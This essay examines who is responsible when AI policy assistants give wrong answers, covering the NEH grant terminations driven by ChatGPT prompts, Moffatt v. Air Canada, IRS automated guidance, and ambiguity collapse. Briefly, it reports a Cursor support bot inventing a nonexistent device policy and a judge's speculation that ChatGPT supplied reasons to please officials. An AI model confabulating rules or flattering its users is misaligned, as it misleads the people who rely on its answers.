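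A federal judge has expressed cautious interest in the idea. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), the parties disputed whether a man's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom found that the dictionaries didn't settle the matter, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that such work could count as landscaping. Google's Bard was more equivocal. The man lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment, so the court never had to decide whether the work was landscaping.

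Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts. He argues mainly that models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and courts generally give words their ordinary meaning. He recommends models as one aid among several and calls his position "a pretty firm 'maybe'". *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critical reply to Arbel and Hoffman, argues that supporters of the method need something more and don't yet have a plausible account of what that is.

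Newsom's argument is weaker for a company's gift rule than for an insurance policy. A model may know how most people use "modest", but a company that has just been through a bribery scandal may mean something much stricter. Its legal department can write down that stricter definition, and the company can give it to both the policy assistant and its managers.

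## The view that the organisation answers for what its tool says

On this view, a company should answer for what its policy assistant tells employees, as it would for a leaflet or a helpdesk clerk. The company chose the tool, loaded the documents and wrote the instructions. Only the company can change the answer for every employee at once, for example by giving the tool a stricter definition of "modest" hospitality. It can also read the logs to see what people ask, while an employee asking about a dinner invitation sees only her own answer.

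The best argument for holding the organisation responsible is that it may be able to prevent errors more cheaply than its staff can. Scholars of law and economics often argue that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 employees ask a question that the tool gets wrong. If each spends 20 minutes checking the answer against the rule, that takes about 333 hours in total. A lawyer who tried the same question before launch might have found the mistake in an hour. The organisation also keeps whatever the tool saves, so it would be odd to leave the cost of errors with the staff it told to use the tool.

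The argument has gaps, since only the employee knows that her host is bidding for a contract, and only the model's developer knows when the model is about to change. But the company, unlike an employee, can instruct the tool to ask about bids, and can negotiate for notice of changes, or for compensation, when it buys the model.

A court may have to decide whose statement the tool's answer was, and then what the organisation must do about it. In two prominent cases, from New York and British Columbia, the organisation tried to distance itself from its chatbot and failed. The law is much less settled on what an organisation owes someone who relied on a wrong answer, especially when the organisation is a government.

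### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, officials terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant-holders sued in two cases, which the court joined. The lead case is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

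Normally, expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council all consider an application before the agency's chair decides. Grant terminations were rare. A senior official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple, involving people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff first rated grants made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up to cut spending, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience of government, managing grants or judging humanities projects.

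Fox looked for more grants to end among those staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither official read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

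The question was very broad, and ChatGPT applied the DEI label broadly in response. It classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI, and its explanation only restated the subject and added a hashtag. It did the same for a whaling museum's display of a whale skeleton, because the museum hoped to make the experience "inclusive". It also flagged the restoration of a house in Albany, New York, for celebrating Dutch colonial culture.

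Two other grants bear on the claim that a tool treats similar cases alike. One would have paid for discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes. The other brought veterans and other West Texans together to discuss literature about war, and ChatGPT answered no, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon attributed the difference to race. ChatGPT may have applied that distinction consistently, but the government could not lawfully draw it.

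Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, didn't know where the explanations came from. He asked the officials to spare projects whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, but told them it was "your decision", and they refused. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters under his name. Congress had in effect made the chair the policy owner, but he had lost control of both the rule and the decisions.

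The letter that McMahon reproduces cites the president's agenda and mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which showed that anyone had used an AI tool. The tool's use emerged only after McMahon ordered fuller disclosure, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Without that order, the grant-holders might never have been able to argue about the tool.

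### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued that if anything had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results as their own. She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She also pointed out that lawyers who file court papers with citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but most accept their punishment.

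Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". This defence would have been stronger if he had checked them, but the government couldn't name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. In his testimony he defended its classifications, including how it classified a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

Only part of this reasoning fits an ordinary policy assistant. The DOGE officials were looking for grants to end, asked a question that would help them, and endorsed the answers. A company that buys an assistant to explain its gift rule also chooses and instructs the tool, but it hasn't asked for a wrong answer and may never see one if the assistant gives it. The company hasn't adopted a particular answer unless somebody with authority acts on it, so a court would otherwise need another reason to hold the company liable.

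McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. This is speculation, and her ruling doesn't depend on it. The words "at all" in the prompt could explain many of the odd answers.

Much of the ruling would stand if nobody had used AI. McMahon found the terminations unlawful on several grounds:

| Ground | Main facts | Does it depend on ChatGPT? |
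|---|---|---|
| No authority in statute | DOGE officials took decisions that Congress had not given them power to take | No |
| Discrimination by political association | Officials targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them | No |
| Discrimination by viewpoint | Officials marked 1,057 grants as DEI and ended them for that reason alone | Partly: staff ratings also fed the lists |
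| Unequal treatment by race, religion, sex and other traits | Fox searched for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations turned on such traits | Partly: the word searches came first |

A more accurate tool would not have made the terminations lawful either. McMahon stressed that it did not matter whether a grant actually concerned DEI, because the government may not withdraw a grant to penalise a viewpoint. The statute also tells the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, so the officials had instructed the tool to flag grants for cancellation because of something Congress treats as a reason to fund them. The case is therefore good authority that a government is responsible for a tool's output once it has adopted it, but it does not establish that a vague prompt is unlawful in itself.

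The uniform process helped the grant-holders in one respect. People who sue as a class must show that their claims raise a common question, which is hard when many managers each used their own discretion. Here the same officials had applied the same procedure to everyone within days, so McMahon could rule for about 1,400 grant-holders together. If a policy assistant gave 1,000 people the same wrong answer, they could likewise find it easier to bring one claim.

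Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) dates the ruling to 7 May 2026 and reports that McMahon had already blocked the terminations in July 2025, pending trial. Her final order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected grant-holder about the ruling, and bars it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. The ruling came more than a year after the letters went out. It declared that they had no legal effect but didn't order immediate payment.

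### A wrong answer about a refund

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the facts of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot, which told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. He relied on this answer, but the airline required passengers to ask for the discount before they travelled, and it refused his claim.

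Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's summary of the argument, though people often quote them as the airline's own.

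Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He had to decide whether the airline owed its customer a duty of care, whether its statement was untrue and careless, and whether the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He needed hardly any law specific to AI, as Mondaq observes, and could have asked the same questions about a statement in a leaflet.

The airline also pointed out that its website gave the correct policy, and the chatbot's answer linked to that page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. This matters for organisations that rely on citations to protect them, because the link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline for the chatbot's wrong answer.

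The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Mondaq warns against giving it more authority than it has. A judge elsewhere could still find its reasoning persuasive, since many legal systems have a similar rule about careless statements.

The award was small, which weakens the argument that liability prevents errors. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 1,000 customers C$650 each, and ten of them claim. The company pays C$6,500 for a mistake that cost its customers C$650,000. If fixing the chatbot would cost C$50,000, the company saves money by leaving it alone. Liability encourages an organisation to prevent errors only when enough people notice them and claim, or when those affected can sue together, as the grant-holders did.

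Customers sometimes react faster than any court. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that switching between computers logged them out. A support bot told one of them that this was because of a new policy limiting each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. PYMNTS calls this kind of error confabulation, in which a system fills a gap in its knowledge with something that sounds like a real rule. Some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and a co-founder apologised publicly and said the company would label AI replies to support emails. The company treated the bot's answer as its own problem, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Employees seldom have this kind of leverage over a tool at work.

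### What a disclaimer does

A warning that answers may contain errors can make it less reasonable to rely on them, but how much less depends on what else the organisation has done to invite trust. Mondaq contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one inside a customer's account that greets her by name and tells her when a payment is due. She has far more reason to trust the second. A general warning may count for little there if the chatbot also answers without qualification and she struggles to reach a person.

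By this measure, many assistants for staff invite a good deal of trust, because they sit behind a company login, carry the company's name and answer questions that the company has encouraged staff to ask. A specific warning, such as "ask the legal department before you accept anything from a bidder", should protect the company better than "AI can make mistakes", because employees can act on it. The company could go further and tell staff to check every answer, but the tool would save much less time if they all did, and a court may give the warning little weight if the company knows that they don't.

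A chatbot's lack of authority doesn't always protect the organisation either. A bot that cannot waive a fee can still tell a customer that she owes nothing, and she may then miss the deadline. Even if she has no right to a waiver, she might have a good claim for the loss the wrong answer caused.

An organisation can also get into trouble when its tool makes no false statements. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank can be obliged to investigate an error if the customer reports it in time and with certain details. The report can be oral. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit accounts, generally requires written notice to a particular address. Whether a message to a chatbot counts as notice depends on the rule, the wording and the bank's procedures. Similarly, an employee might type "I need an accommodation", meaning an adjustment for a disability, and get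 an accurate summary of the policy from the assistant. If nobody in HR sees the request, the employer may fail in a legal duty, and a disclaimer about accuracy would not help.

### When wrong advice does not bind a government

Public bodies can have a defence that Air Canada lacked. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a former navy welder who would lose his disability pension if he earned too much. He wanted to work overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked a navy personnel office about the limit. The staff gave him an old rule that Congress had since tightened. He relied on their advice, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

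The court ruled against him, even though the advice was wrong. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury may pay out money only as Congress has authorised, so an official's mistake could not create a right to a payment. The majority also feared that agencies would give the public less information if they had to pay for every wrong statement. They did not decide whether a claim that didn't seek public money might succeed. Someone who loses a federal benefit after bad advice from an agency's chatbot would face the same obstacle, and people who rely on informal US tax guidance face a similar one.

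This is consistent with the ruling on the humanities grants. Those grant-holders asked a court to undo something the government had done to them, whereas the welder wanted a payment that the statute denied him. A government will therefore find it harder to deny responsibility for a tool's output when its own officials have acted on it than when a member of the public has.

The court's worry about losing information applies to companies too. A company that must pay for each wrong answer may switch its assistant off or make it refuse difficult questions. Staff would then go back to asking colleagues, whose answers nobody records. This risk is a reason to limit what an organisation must pay for honest mistakes, but the organisation is still responsible for the answers its assistant gives.

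*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian case, raises the possibility that an official letter can contain no decision. A tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter told a taxpayer that he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000, apparently including interest, by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said it had sent the letter in error.

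Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had never concluded that the taxpayer should be let off the remaining interest, so the taxpayer had no decision to enforce. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the law has to adapt to automation and that officials should not be able to disown what looks like a decision by pointing to what was or wasn't in their minds.

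If courts applied the majority's reasoning to policy assistants, a public body could let a tool answer thousands of questions and later deny having decided any of them. But the same reasoning could help someone a tool had turned down, because an official with a duty to decide her case would still have to decide it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own.

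### An employee who relied on the tool

Suppose the £90 dinner does break the gift rule, and the company disciplines the employee despite its assistant's answer that the dinner was allowed. Her legal protection depends heavily on where she works. In Britain, if she qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal, a tribunal would ask whether the employer acted reasonably in treating her conduct as sufficient reason to dismiss her. She could argue that a reasonable employer doesn't sack people for following a tool it told them to use. In the US, most private-sector employees can lose their jobs for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the same argument may not help her unless her contract requires good cause.

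What she told the assistant also matters. If she left out the supplier's bid, the company has good grounds for not accepting the answer as an excuse. If she mentioned the bid and the assistant still said yes, the conversation log is her best evidence. The company holds that log, so she needs a right to see it or a copy of her own.

Asking the tool first can also help an employee with outside investigators, but mainly where the offence depends on what she knew or intended. In a test, the chatbot Ethos approved a foreign official's flight to Hawaii. An employee who actually bought the ticket could have faced questions under the main US law on bribing foreign officials, which applies to people who act corruptly. The bot's approval would be some evidence that she had acted openly and in good faith, but it would not make an improper payment lawful. US courts sometimes excuse people who relied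 on a government official's assurance that their conduct was legal, but an employer's chatbot cannot give that assurance.

The approval would be damaging for the company. US law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, even if they disobeyed instructions, and here the employee would have followed them. In the UK, a company whose staff pay bribes on its behalf can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A prosecutor could use the chatbot's answer to argue that they were inadequate.

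Employers have the least room for argument where the law places a duty directly on them. Mondaq mentions an internal chatbot that tells an employee that leave is unavailable. If a statute gives her the right to that leave, she may not need to prove that she relied on the chatbot or that it had any authority, because the employer owed her the leave and didn't provide it. Mondaq also mentions a chatbot that tells an employee that an incident doesn't need to be escalated. If the incident was a leak of customers' data, the customers could complain that the company failed to deal with it, and the chatbot's answer would be a weak defence.

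An employee who loses her own money has a harder case than Moffatt did. Suppose the assistant tells her she can claim for a hotel, and the finance department then refuses to pay. She could argue that the company gave her careless advice and that she reasonably relied on it. The company could reply that her contract requires her to follow the written expenses policy, whereas an airline passenger has no duty to study the airline's rules. The strength of that reply should depend on why the company introduced the assistant. adidas chose its tool because staff engaged little with policy documents, and an employer with that motive has a weak case for insisting that she should have read the document instead.

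## The view that a tool's answers are official guidance and need procedures

The fourth view concerns what an organisation should do before anyone loses out and liability becomes an issue. Its supporters argue that people treat a tool's answers as official guidance, so the organisation should draft, check and publish them with the same care as its written guidance.

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, make the fullest case for this view in *Automated Agencies* (2023). The article builds on their 2022 report for the US government, and a book followed in 2025. They start from the fact that most people can't afford a lawyer or make sense of a statute. People therefore follow the official explanation, which binds them in practice even if it has no legal force. Automated answers may influence people more than a leaflet does because they arrive at once, address the reader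 as "you" and seem to fit her circumstances.

Yet these answers get less scrutiny than printed guides. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also explains tax law in print, and groups within the agency review, discuss and document every change to those guides, according to *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), a post on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing that summarises the professors' earlier work. The IRS doesn't announce changes to the answers in its online tool. US agencies must also normally publish a draft of any rule that binds the public and consider comments on it, but explanations of the law are exempt, and none of the tools the professors studied had gone through this process.

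The claim that people act on the answers has the least evidence. Blank and Osofsky did not interview users. They cite the IRS tool's traffic, more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year, and marketing research on how people respond to messages that address them personally. Neither measures how many people followed an answer, although it seems unlikely that so many would ask a tax tool a question and then ignore the reply.

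### Simplexity

The professors call the main fault in these answers "simplexity". An agency presents complex law as if it were simple, without changing the law or telling people what it has left out. A legislature can make the law simpler by abolishing an exception, but if an agency just doesn't mention the exception, the law stays as complicated as before and fewer people realize it.

Simplexity can also occur with a gift rule, if the rule allows "modest hospitality" but the assistant tells everyone that the limit is £50. If the company instead replaced "modest hospitality" with a £50 limit, it would make the rule itself simpler.

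Some automated answers make unsettled law look settled. The IRS tool gave an unqualified yes on deducting the cost of an MBA, although courts had ruled both ways. Other answers are too narrow. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year don't usually affect permanent residence. This is correct, but an absence of more than six months can disrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship, and a lawyer would probably have mentioned that. To find this warning through Emma, the user had to click a link about a different requirement and then read the web page that opened beneath the chat.

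### A swimming scholarship

The IRS tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, began in 2008 as an internal system for the agency's telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from the printed guides. The IRS found that the system made their answers faster, more accurate and more consistent, and opened a version to the public in 2010. The version the professors studied contained no language model. A user picked one of 55 topics and answered set questions, and the tool displayed a result that staff had written in advance.

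In one of the professors' examples, a university offers a student a swimming scholarship. Under the offer letter, she receives the money only if she is eligible to compete, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements. She may also have to help with fundraising and promotion. Her parents ask the tool whether the scholarship is taxable.

The tool asks how much of the scholarship was "payment for services" that she had to perform to receive it. They think of the swim meets and fundraising, and select "All". After a few more questions, the tool tells them the scholarship is taxable because she received it for services.

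A 1977 IRS ruling uses a different test, under which an athletic scholarship can be tax-free if the university would not cancel it when an injury, for example, kept the student from taking part. None of the tool's questions cover this. Parents who do not know about the ruling would naturally count competing for the university as a service.

The tool may have given the right answer in this example. An offer that depends on meeting health requirements might well lapse if the student were injured, and then the ruling wouldn't help her. Blank and Osofsky claim only that the family could have had legal grounds for not reporting the scholarship as income, and even that is uncertain on these facts. But the tool didn't ask whether the scholarship would continue after an injury. The ruling depends on that fact, and a student whose scholarship would continue could have received the same answer.

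### What protection a taxpayer has

If the scholarship is in fact exempt, the student pays tax she doesn't owe. The IRS is unlikely to point this out. She can generally claim a refund within three years of filing, but only if she learns of the mistake.

Mistakes in the taxpayer's favour are more likely to be discovered, because the IRS may audit the return. For example, the tool answered without qualification that the cost of artificial teeth is deductible, although the law restricts deductions for cosmetic treatment. If someone relies on that answer to deduct purely cosmetic dental work, the IRS can still demand the tax, because the tool's answers don't bind the agency, and it may add a penalty.

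Her defences against the penalty are limited. She could argue that she had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but she would need to rely on sources from an official list, such as statutes, regulations and court decisions, and the tool is not on it. Another provision cancels penalties that result from mistaken written advice by the IRS, but the tool's answer page carries a notice that its answers are not advice of that kind. She could still argue that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, but whether that works depends on the circumstances.

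Procedurally Taxing notes that relying on what IRS telephone staff say doesn't protect taxpayers from penalties either. A richer taxpayer can pay a lawyer for a written opinion, which does help against some penalties. The professors worry that this is unfair, because people who depend on free official explanations get the least protection when those explanations are wrong.

### What officials said about checking answers

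*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, a chapter of Blank and Osofsky's book (2025), draws on research they conducted from 2019 to 2023. They looked at the automated guidance of every federal agency and examined Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant in depth. In autumn 2021 they also conducted ten interviews with officials from the immigration service, the IRS, the federal student aid office and the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies develop such tools. Agencies without well-developed tools did not take part.

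Ten interviews can't establish how common an attitude is across the government. The study also gives no error rate, because the professors chose questions to illustrate the problem and present the results as examples.

According to the interviews, the agencies' lawyers or central offices generally had to approve the content of automated answers. Some officials took this approval as proof that the answers were right. One insisted that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate" and that the tool could only pick the wrong topic. Agencies therefore tracked how often a tool replied that it didn't know, and asked users whether they had found what they wanted. Neither check would catch the scholarship problem, because the parents got a clear answer and had no reason to complain.

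How agencies corrected answers was less clear. Blank and Osofsky could not always tell who was responsible for monitoring changes in the law. One official found updates easier when the law changed than when guidance gradually went out of date. In some agencies, the people programming the tool didn't know who had the final say on its legal content. No agency kept a public archive of old answers, so someone who followed an answer might be unable to show months later what it had been.

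Some officials also believed that the tools provided only information and that the public didn't rely on them. One of these officials confirmed that the agency's tool carried no general warning against relying on it.

### Colorado's benefits system

Danielle Citron, another American law professor, had already warned in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software could change the law without anyone deciding to change it. Her best-known example is the computer system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Programmers had to translate the rules into code, and they got more than 900 of them wrong. One faulty rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law.

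In Citron's view, the programmers had in effect made new rules without the publication and public comment that the law requires. She wanted agencies to test these systems, make their code public and keep a record of the rules behind each decision. She also opposed automating any policy that had not been through a formal rule-making process. Applied to policy assistants, that standard would exclude many of their source documents because they are informal guidance.

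The Colorado system decided cases itself, so a wrong rule took effect at once, whereas the tax tool leaves people to complete their own returns. Blank and Osofsky point out that earlier research mostly concerned automated decisions like Colorado's, although Citron does mention automated advice. Citron's problem was easier to solve in one respect, because an auditor could find the faulty rule in Colorado's code and correct it. A policy assistant built on a language model may have no line of code that contains the rule it applied.

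### What the professors proposed and what the government adopted

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work, commissioned the professors' 2022 report. In June 2022, its members adopted 20 recommendations based on the report, which appear in Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*. The professors' own list, published in 2023 under five headings, goes further.

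| Heading | Blank and Osofsky | ACUS |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Warn users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with the answer; date the answers; archive changes; publish whole decision trees | Be open about limits when the law is unclear; give the date of the last update; archive changes; publish pre-written questions and answers |
| Reliance | Let some answers bind the agency; let users cite any answer they reasonably relied on as a defence against penalties; provide a downloadable record | Consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence, and announce the position; provide a dated record |
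| Disclaimers | State whether answers bind the agency or protect against penalties, and that the tool isn't human | Announce prominently if the agency claims the right to depart from an answer; state that the tool isn't human |
| Process | Publish who is responsible for what; bring in outside experts; assess the use of outside vendors | Publish procedures for design and review; test with users and researchers; assess the use of outside vendors |
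| Accessibility, inclusion and equity | Study who uses the tools; offer a person when the tool can't answer; fund other kinds of help | Fit tools to their users; connect people with staff; keep other routes to the law open |

The two lists differ most on reliance. The professors want an agency to be bound when its tool gives everyone the same text, as Emma does. They exclude answers that depend on what the user types, because a taxpayer could enter false facts to get a convenient result. Even for Emma, they have in mind only statements that don't conflict with the law, so the proposal would help most where the law is unsettled and much less where the tool was wrong. A language model's answer nearly always depends on what the user types, so few of its answers would bind an agency under the proposal.

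Protection from penalties would cover both kinds of answer. A taxpayer could still enter convenient facts, but she would have to show that she reasonably relied on the answer, and existing tax rules might require her to disclose that reliance when she filed her return. ACUS only asks agencies to consider such a defence.

Publishing every answer also requires staff to write the answers in advance. When a tool learns to give different answers over time, ACUS asks the agency to publish how it developed and maintains the learning process. Someone who reads that description might still not know what the tool would tell a taxpayer about a scholarship.

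Procedurally Taxing describes the most demanding idea in the professors' earlier work, a suggestion that all automated guidance might go through central review and public comment. Neither list includes this idea.

### Which agencies complied

In *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, an essay they wrote for The Regulatory Review after the vote, the professors say it is critical that agencies follow ACUS's recommendations, though ACUS cannot require them to.

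It named 11 agencies that had introduced or piloted automated guidance in the previous three years. There is evidence of a change at one of them. Blank and Osofsky write that the Interactive Tax Assistant offered no downloadable record of a session until ACUS adopted its recommendation, which implies that the IRS added one afterwards. The timing suggests that the recommendation helped but doesn't prove it. Nobody appears to have published a check on whether the other ten agencies followed the recommendation, or whether the IRS followed the rest of it. Compliance would be hard to judge, because an agency can "consider" a penalty defence, reject it and still have complied.

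### Cost, delay and plain language

Many officials would object that caveats spoil the answers. "People don't read and they don't want a lot of content", one said in the interviews, and another cited user tests and complaints. The Plain Writing Act also requires agencies to write clearly and concisely. The professors reply that a warning can be one line with a link, and that the IRS has used a caution symbol in a printed guide to mark unsettled points of law. But in their own example of Emma, the warning about citizenship was also behind a link, and they doubted that many users would find it. A short warning in the answer itself seems more promising, but they report no test of whether users would notice it.

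Cost is a more serious objection. The IRS answered only 11 per cent of its calls in 2021. If it had to pay for archives and outside experts, it might have less to spend on answering the phone, or might withdraw the tool and leave people with a phone line that is rarely answered. The professors are not hostile to the tools, and Osofsky told Daly (2025), who interviewed her for her university, that they are "a great way" to help people with basic questions. Agencies could save money by sharing a template instead of each buying its own system. Dating each answer must be cheap, but studying users by race, income and disability would cost more. The professors don't estimate what their proposals would cost, so it is unclear whether the whole package is worth it.

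Procedures also take time. During the pandemic, many US states built chatbots within days, and taxpayers needed to know quickly that the IRS had moved its filing deadline from April to July 2020. Months of public comment would have made the answers useless. However, neither list requires outsiders to approve changes to answers in advance, and an agency can update an archive after making them. Agencies often do the slow work already. Where a team wrote material specially for its tool, lawyers vetted the content, and the process was long and laborious.

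Brochures and telephone staff also simplify the law, but a draft that ACUS circulated in April 2022 gave two reasons for singling out automated tools: they can appear human, and people may find an instant, seemingly personal response more persuasive than a document. These are good reasons for warnings, but weaker reasons to archive only automated answers, since old brochures would be useful to keep too. In 2021, after criticism from taxpayers and their advisers, the IRS committed to archiving some of the frequently asked questions on its website.

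### What carries over to a company

Blank and Osofsky exclude private-sector tools, and part of their argument applies only to governments. The public has a democratic claim to debate the laws that bind it, and agencies have statutory duties to consult. Employees usually have no comparable right to comment on a company's gift policy, although works councils in some countries have a say in certain workplace rules.

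A company has a large advantage over the IRS because it can change its own rules. The IRS can't rewrite a statute that is hard for its tool to explain. A legal department that finds its assistant treating £90 dinners as modest can adopt that reading as a ruling, or put a figure in the rule, so that the simple answer is also correct. But a company can't change outside law, such as the law on bribery or statutory leave, any more than the IRS can. When its assistant answers questions about such law, it needs to tell staff if the answer leaves something out.

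A company can also promise not to discipline an employee who gave the assistant the relevant facts and followed its answer in good faith. ACUS only asked agencies to consider this kind of protection. Requiring the relevant facts would guard against the false entries that worry the professors, and a copy of the conversation would show whether the employee had met that requirement.

Publishing the full instructions works less well for a company's assistant. If staff can see that it refers every dinner above £100 to the legal department, some will book dinners at £99 to avoid review. The company could instead show the complete instructions to its auditors and give staff the date of each answer, the rule behind it and a list of recent changes.

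The professors' concern about unequal access to advice roughly applies to workplaces too. A director who is unsure whether the rules allow a dinner can call the company's lawyer, while a junior sales assistant may have only the chatbot.

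## Whether the tool settles meanings that were open

If a policy assistant only helps people find rules, a phrase like "modest hospitality" should be as open to interpretation after a year of the assistant's answers as it was before. If the answers gradually fix what "modest" means, staff have less left to decide than the search-tool view assumes, and the case for treating the answers as official guidance becomes stronger. Supporters of even-handed answers might welcome a fixed meaning if someone had chosen it well.

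No published study appears to have followed a rule through an organisation to see whether an AI tool settles meanings that the rule left open. The evidence is a theory about how this could happen and several experiments on what models do with rules with more than one reasonable reading.

### What ambiguity collapse covers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one legitimate reading and bypasses the people who would normally choose. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, so the £90 dinner qualifies. They exclude words that have only one sensible meaning in context, such as "bank" in a question about loans. They accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list.

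People settle open meanings all the time. A manager who approves the dinner has also chosen a reading of "modest". The paper gives three reasons for treating a model's choice differently:

- A model is cheap and always available, so many more questions go through one system, and any leaning it has affects all of them.
- People may take a colleague's opinion as something to think about or argue with, but take a model's polished answer as final.
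- A model's choice usually lacks the safeguards of an institution's ruling, such as a named author and a way to challenge it.

The point about scale is hard to dispute. The claim about how people treat answers is tentative, qualified in the paper by "perhaps". The contrast with institutions is too generous to them, because it compares a model with a court or a professional body at its best. A manager who says "that's fine" in a corridor follows no procedure and leaves no record, whereas an AI assistant at least leaves a log.

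### Four risks for an organisation's rules

The paper describes nine harms, of which four matter most for a policy assistant.

One is displaced authority, in which the power to settle a meaning moves from people who must answer for it to the people who design and deploy the model. In our example, the legal department has the authority to define "modest". But the assistant's "yes" depends partly on how a developer trained the model and partly on whoever wrote its instructions, neither of whom owns the policy. The officials who asked ChatGPT about "DEI" without defining it handed over authority in the same way.

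The employee also doesn't learn that "modest" could refer to the price, to what is normal in her trade, or to how the dinner would look to a rival bidder. She may not learn that her case is borderline, either. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under that wording, and a plain yes or no hides this.

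A model can also make a hidden value choice. If a manager asks which applicant is the most "qualified", the word could mean the most productive, the best leader or the easiest to work with. The model picks one meaning and names a candidate as though reporting a fact. In the dinner example, a model that considers only the price treats the gift rule as a rule against extravagance, while one that considers whether the supplier is bidding for a contract treats it as a rule against buying influence.

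The last is interpretive lock-in, in which an early reading becomes the default because later work reuses it. The paper's examples come from outside the workplace. A model might translate a deliberately ambiguous phrase one way, and later editions of the book might copy that translation. Or researchers might have a model label posts as "toxic" and then treat the labels as correct in further studies.

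Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic". They do not measure these harms, though they hope others will. Their paper gives an organisation good reasons to look for the harms but no estimate of how often they occur.

### How one answer could become the rule

Suppose the assistant tells our employee that a £90 dinner is modest. She pastes the answer into an email to a colleague who has a similar invitation. His department copies the email into a template for replying to hospitality requests, and somebody saves the template in a folder that the assistant searches. The assistant then tells the next employee who asks about a £90 dinner that the company considers such dinners modest, although the legal department hasn't decided anything.

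| Step | Observed or only plausible? |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives one reading of an open term | Observed in experiments with other rules |
| An employee pastes the answer into an email | Plausible; no count of how often staff do this |
| A department turns the email into a template | Plausible |
| The template joins the source documents | Plausible where the tool searches shared folders |
| The assistant draws its next answer from the template | Retrieval is built to do this; nobody has observed it with a recycled answer |
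| Staff forget that the rule had other readings | Plausible |

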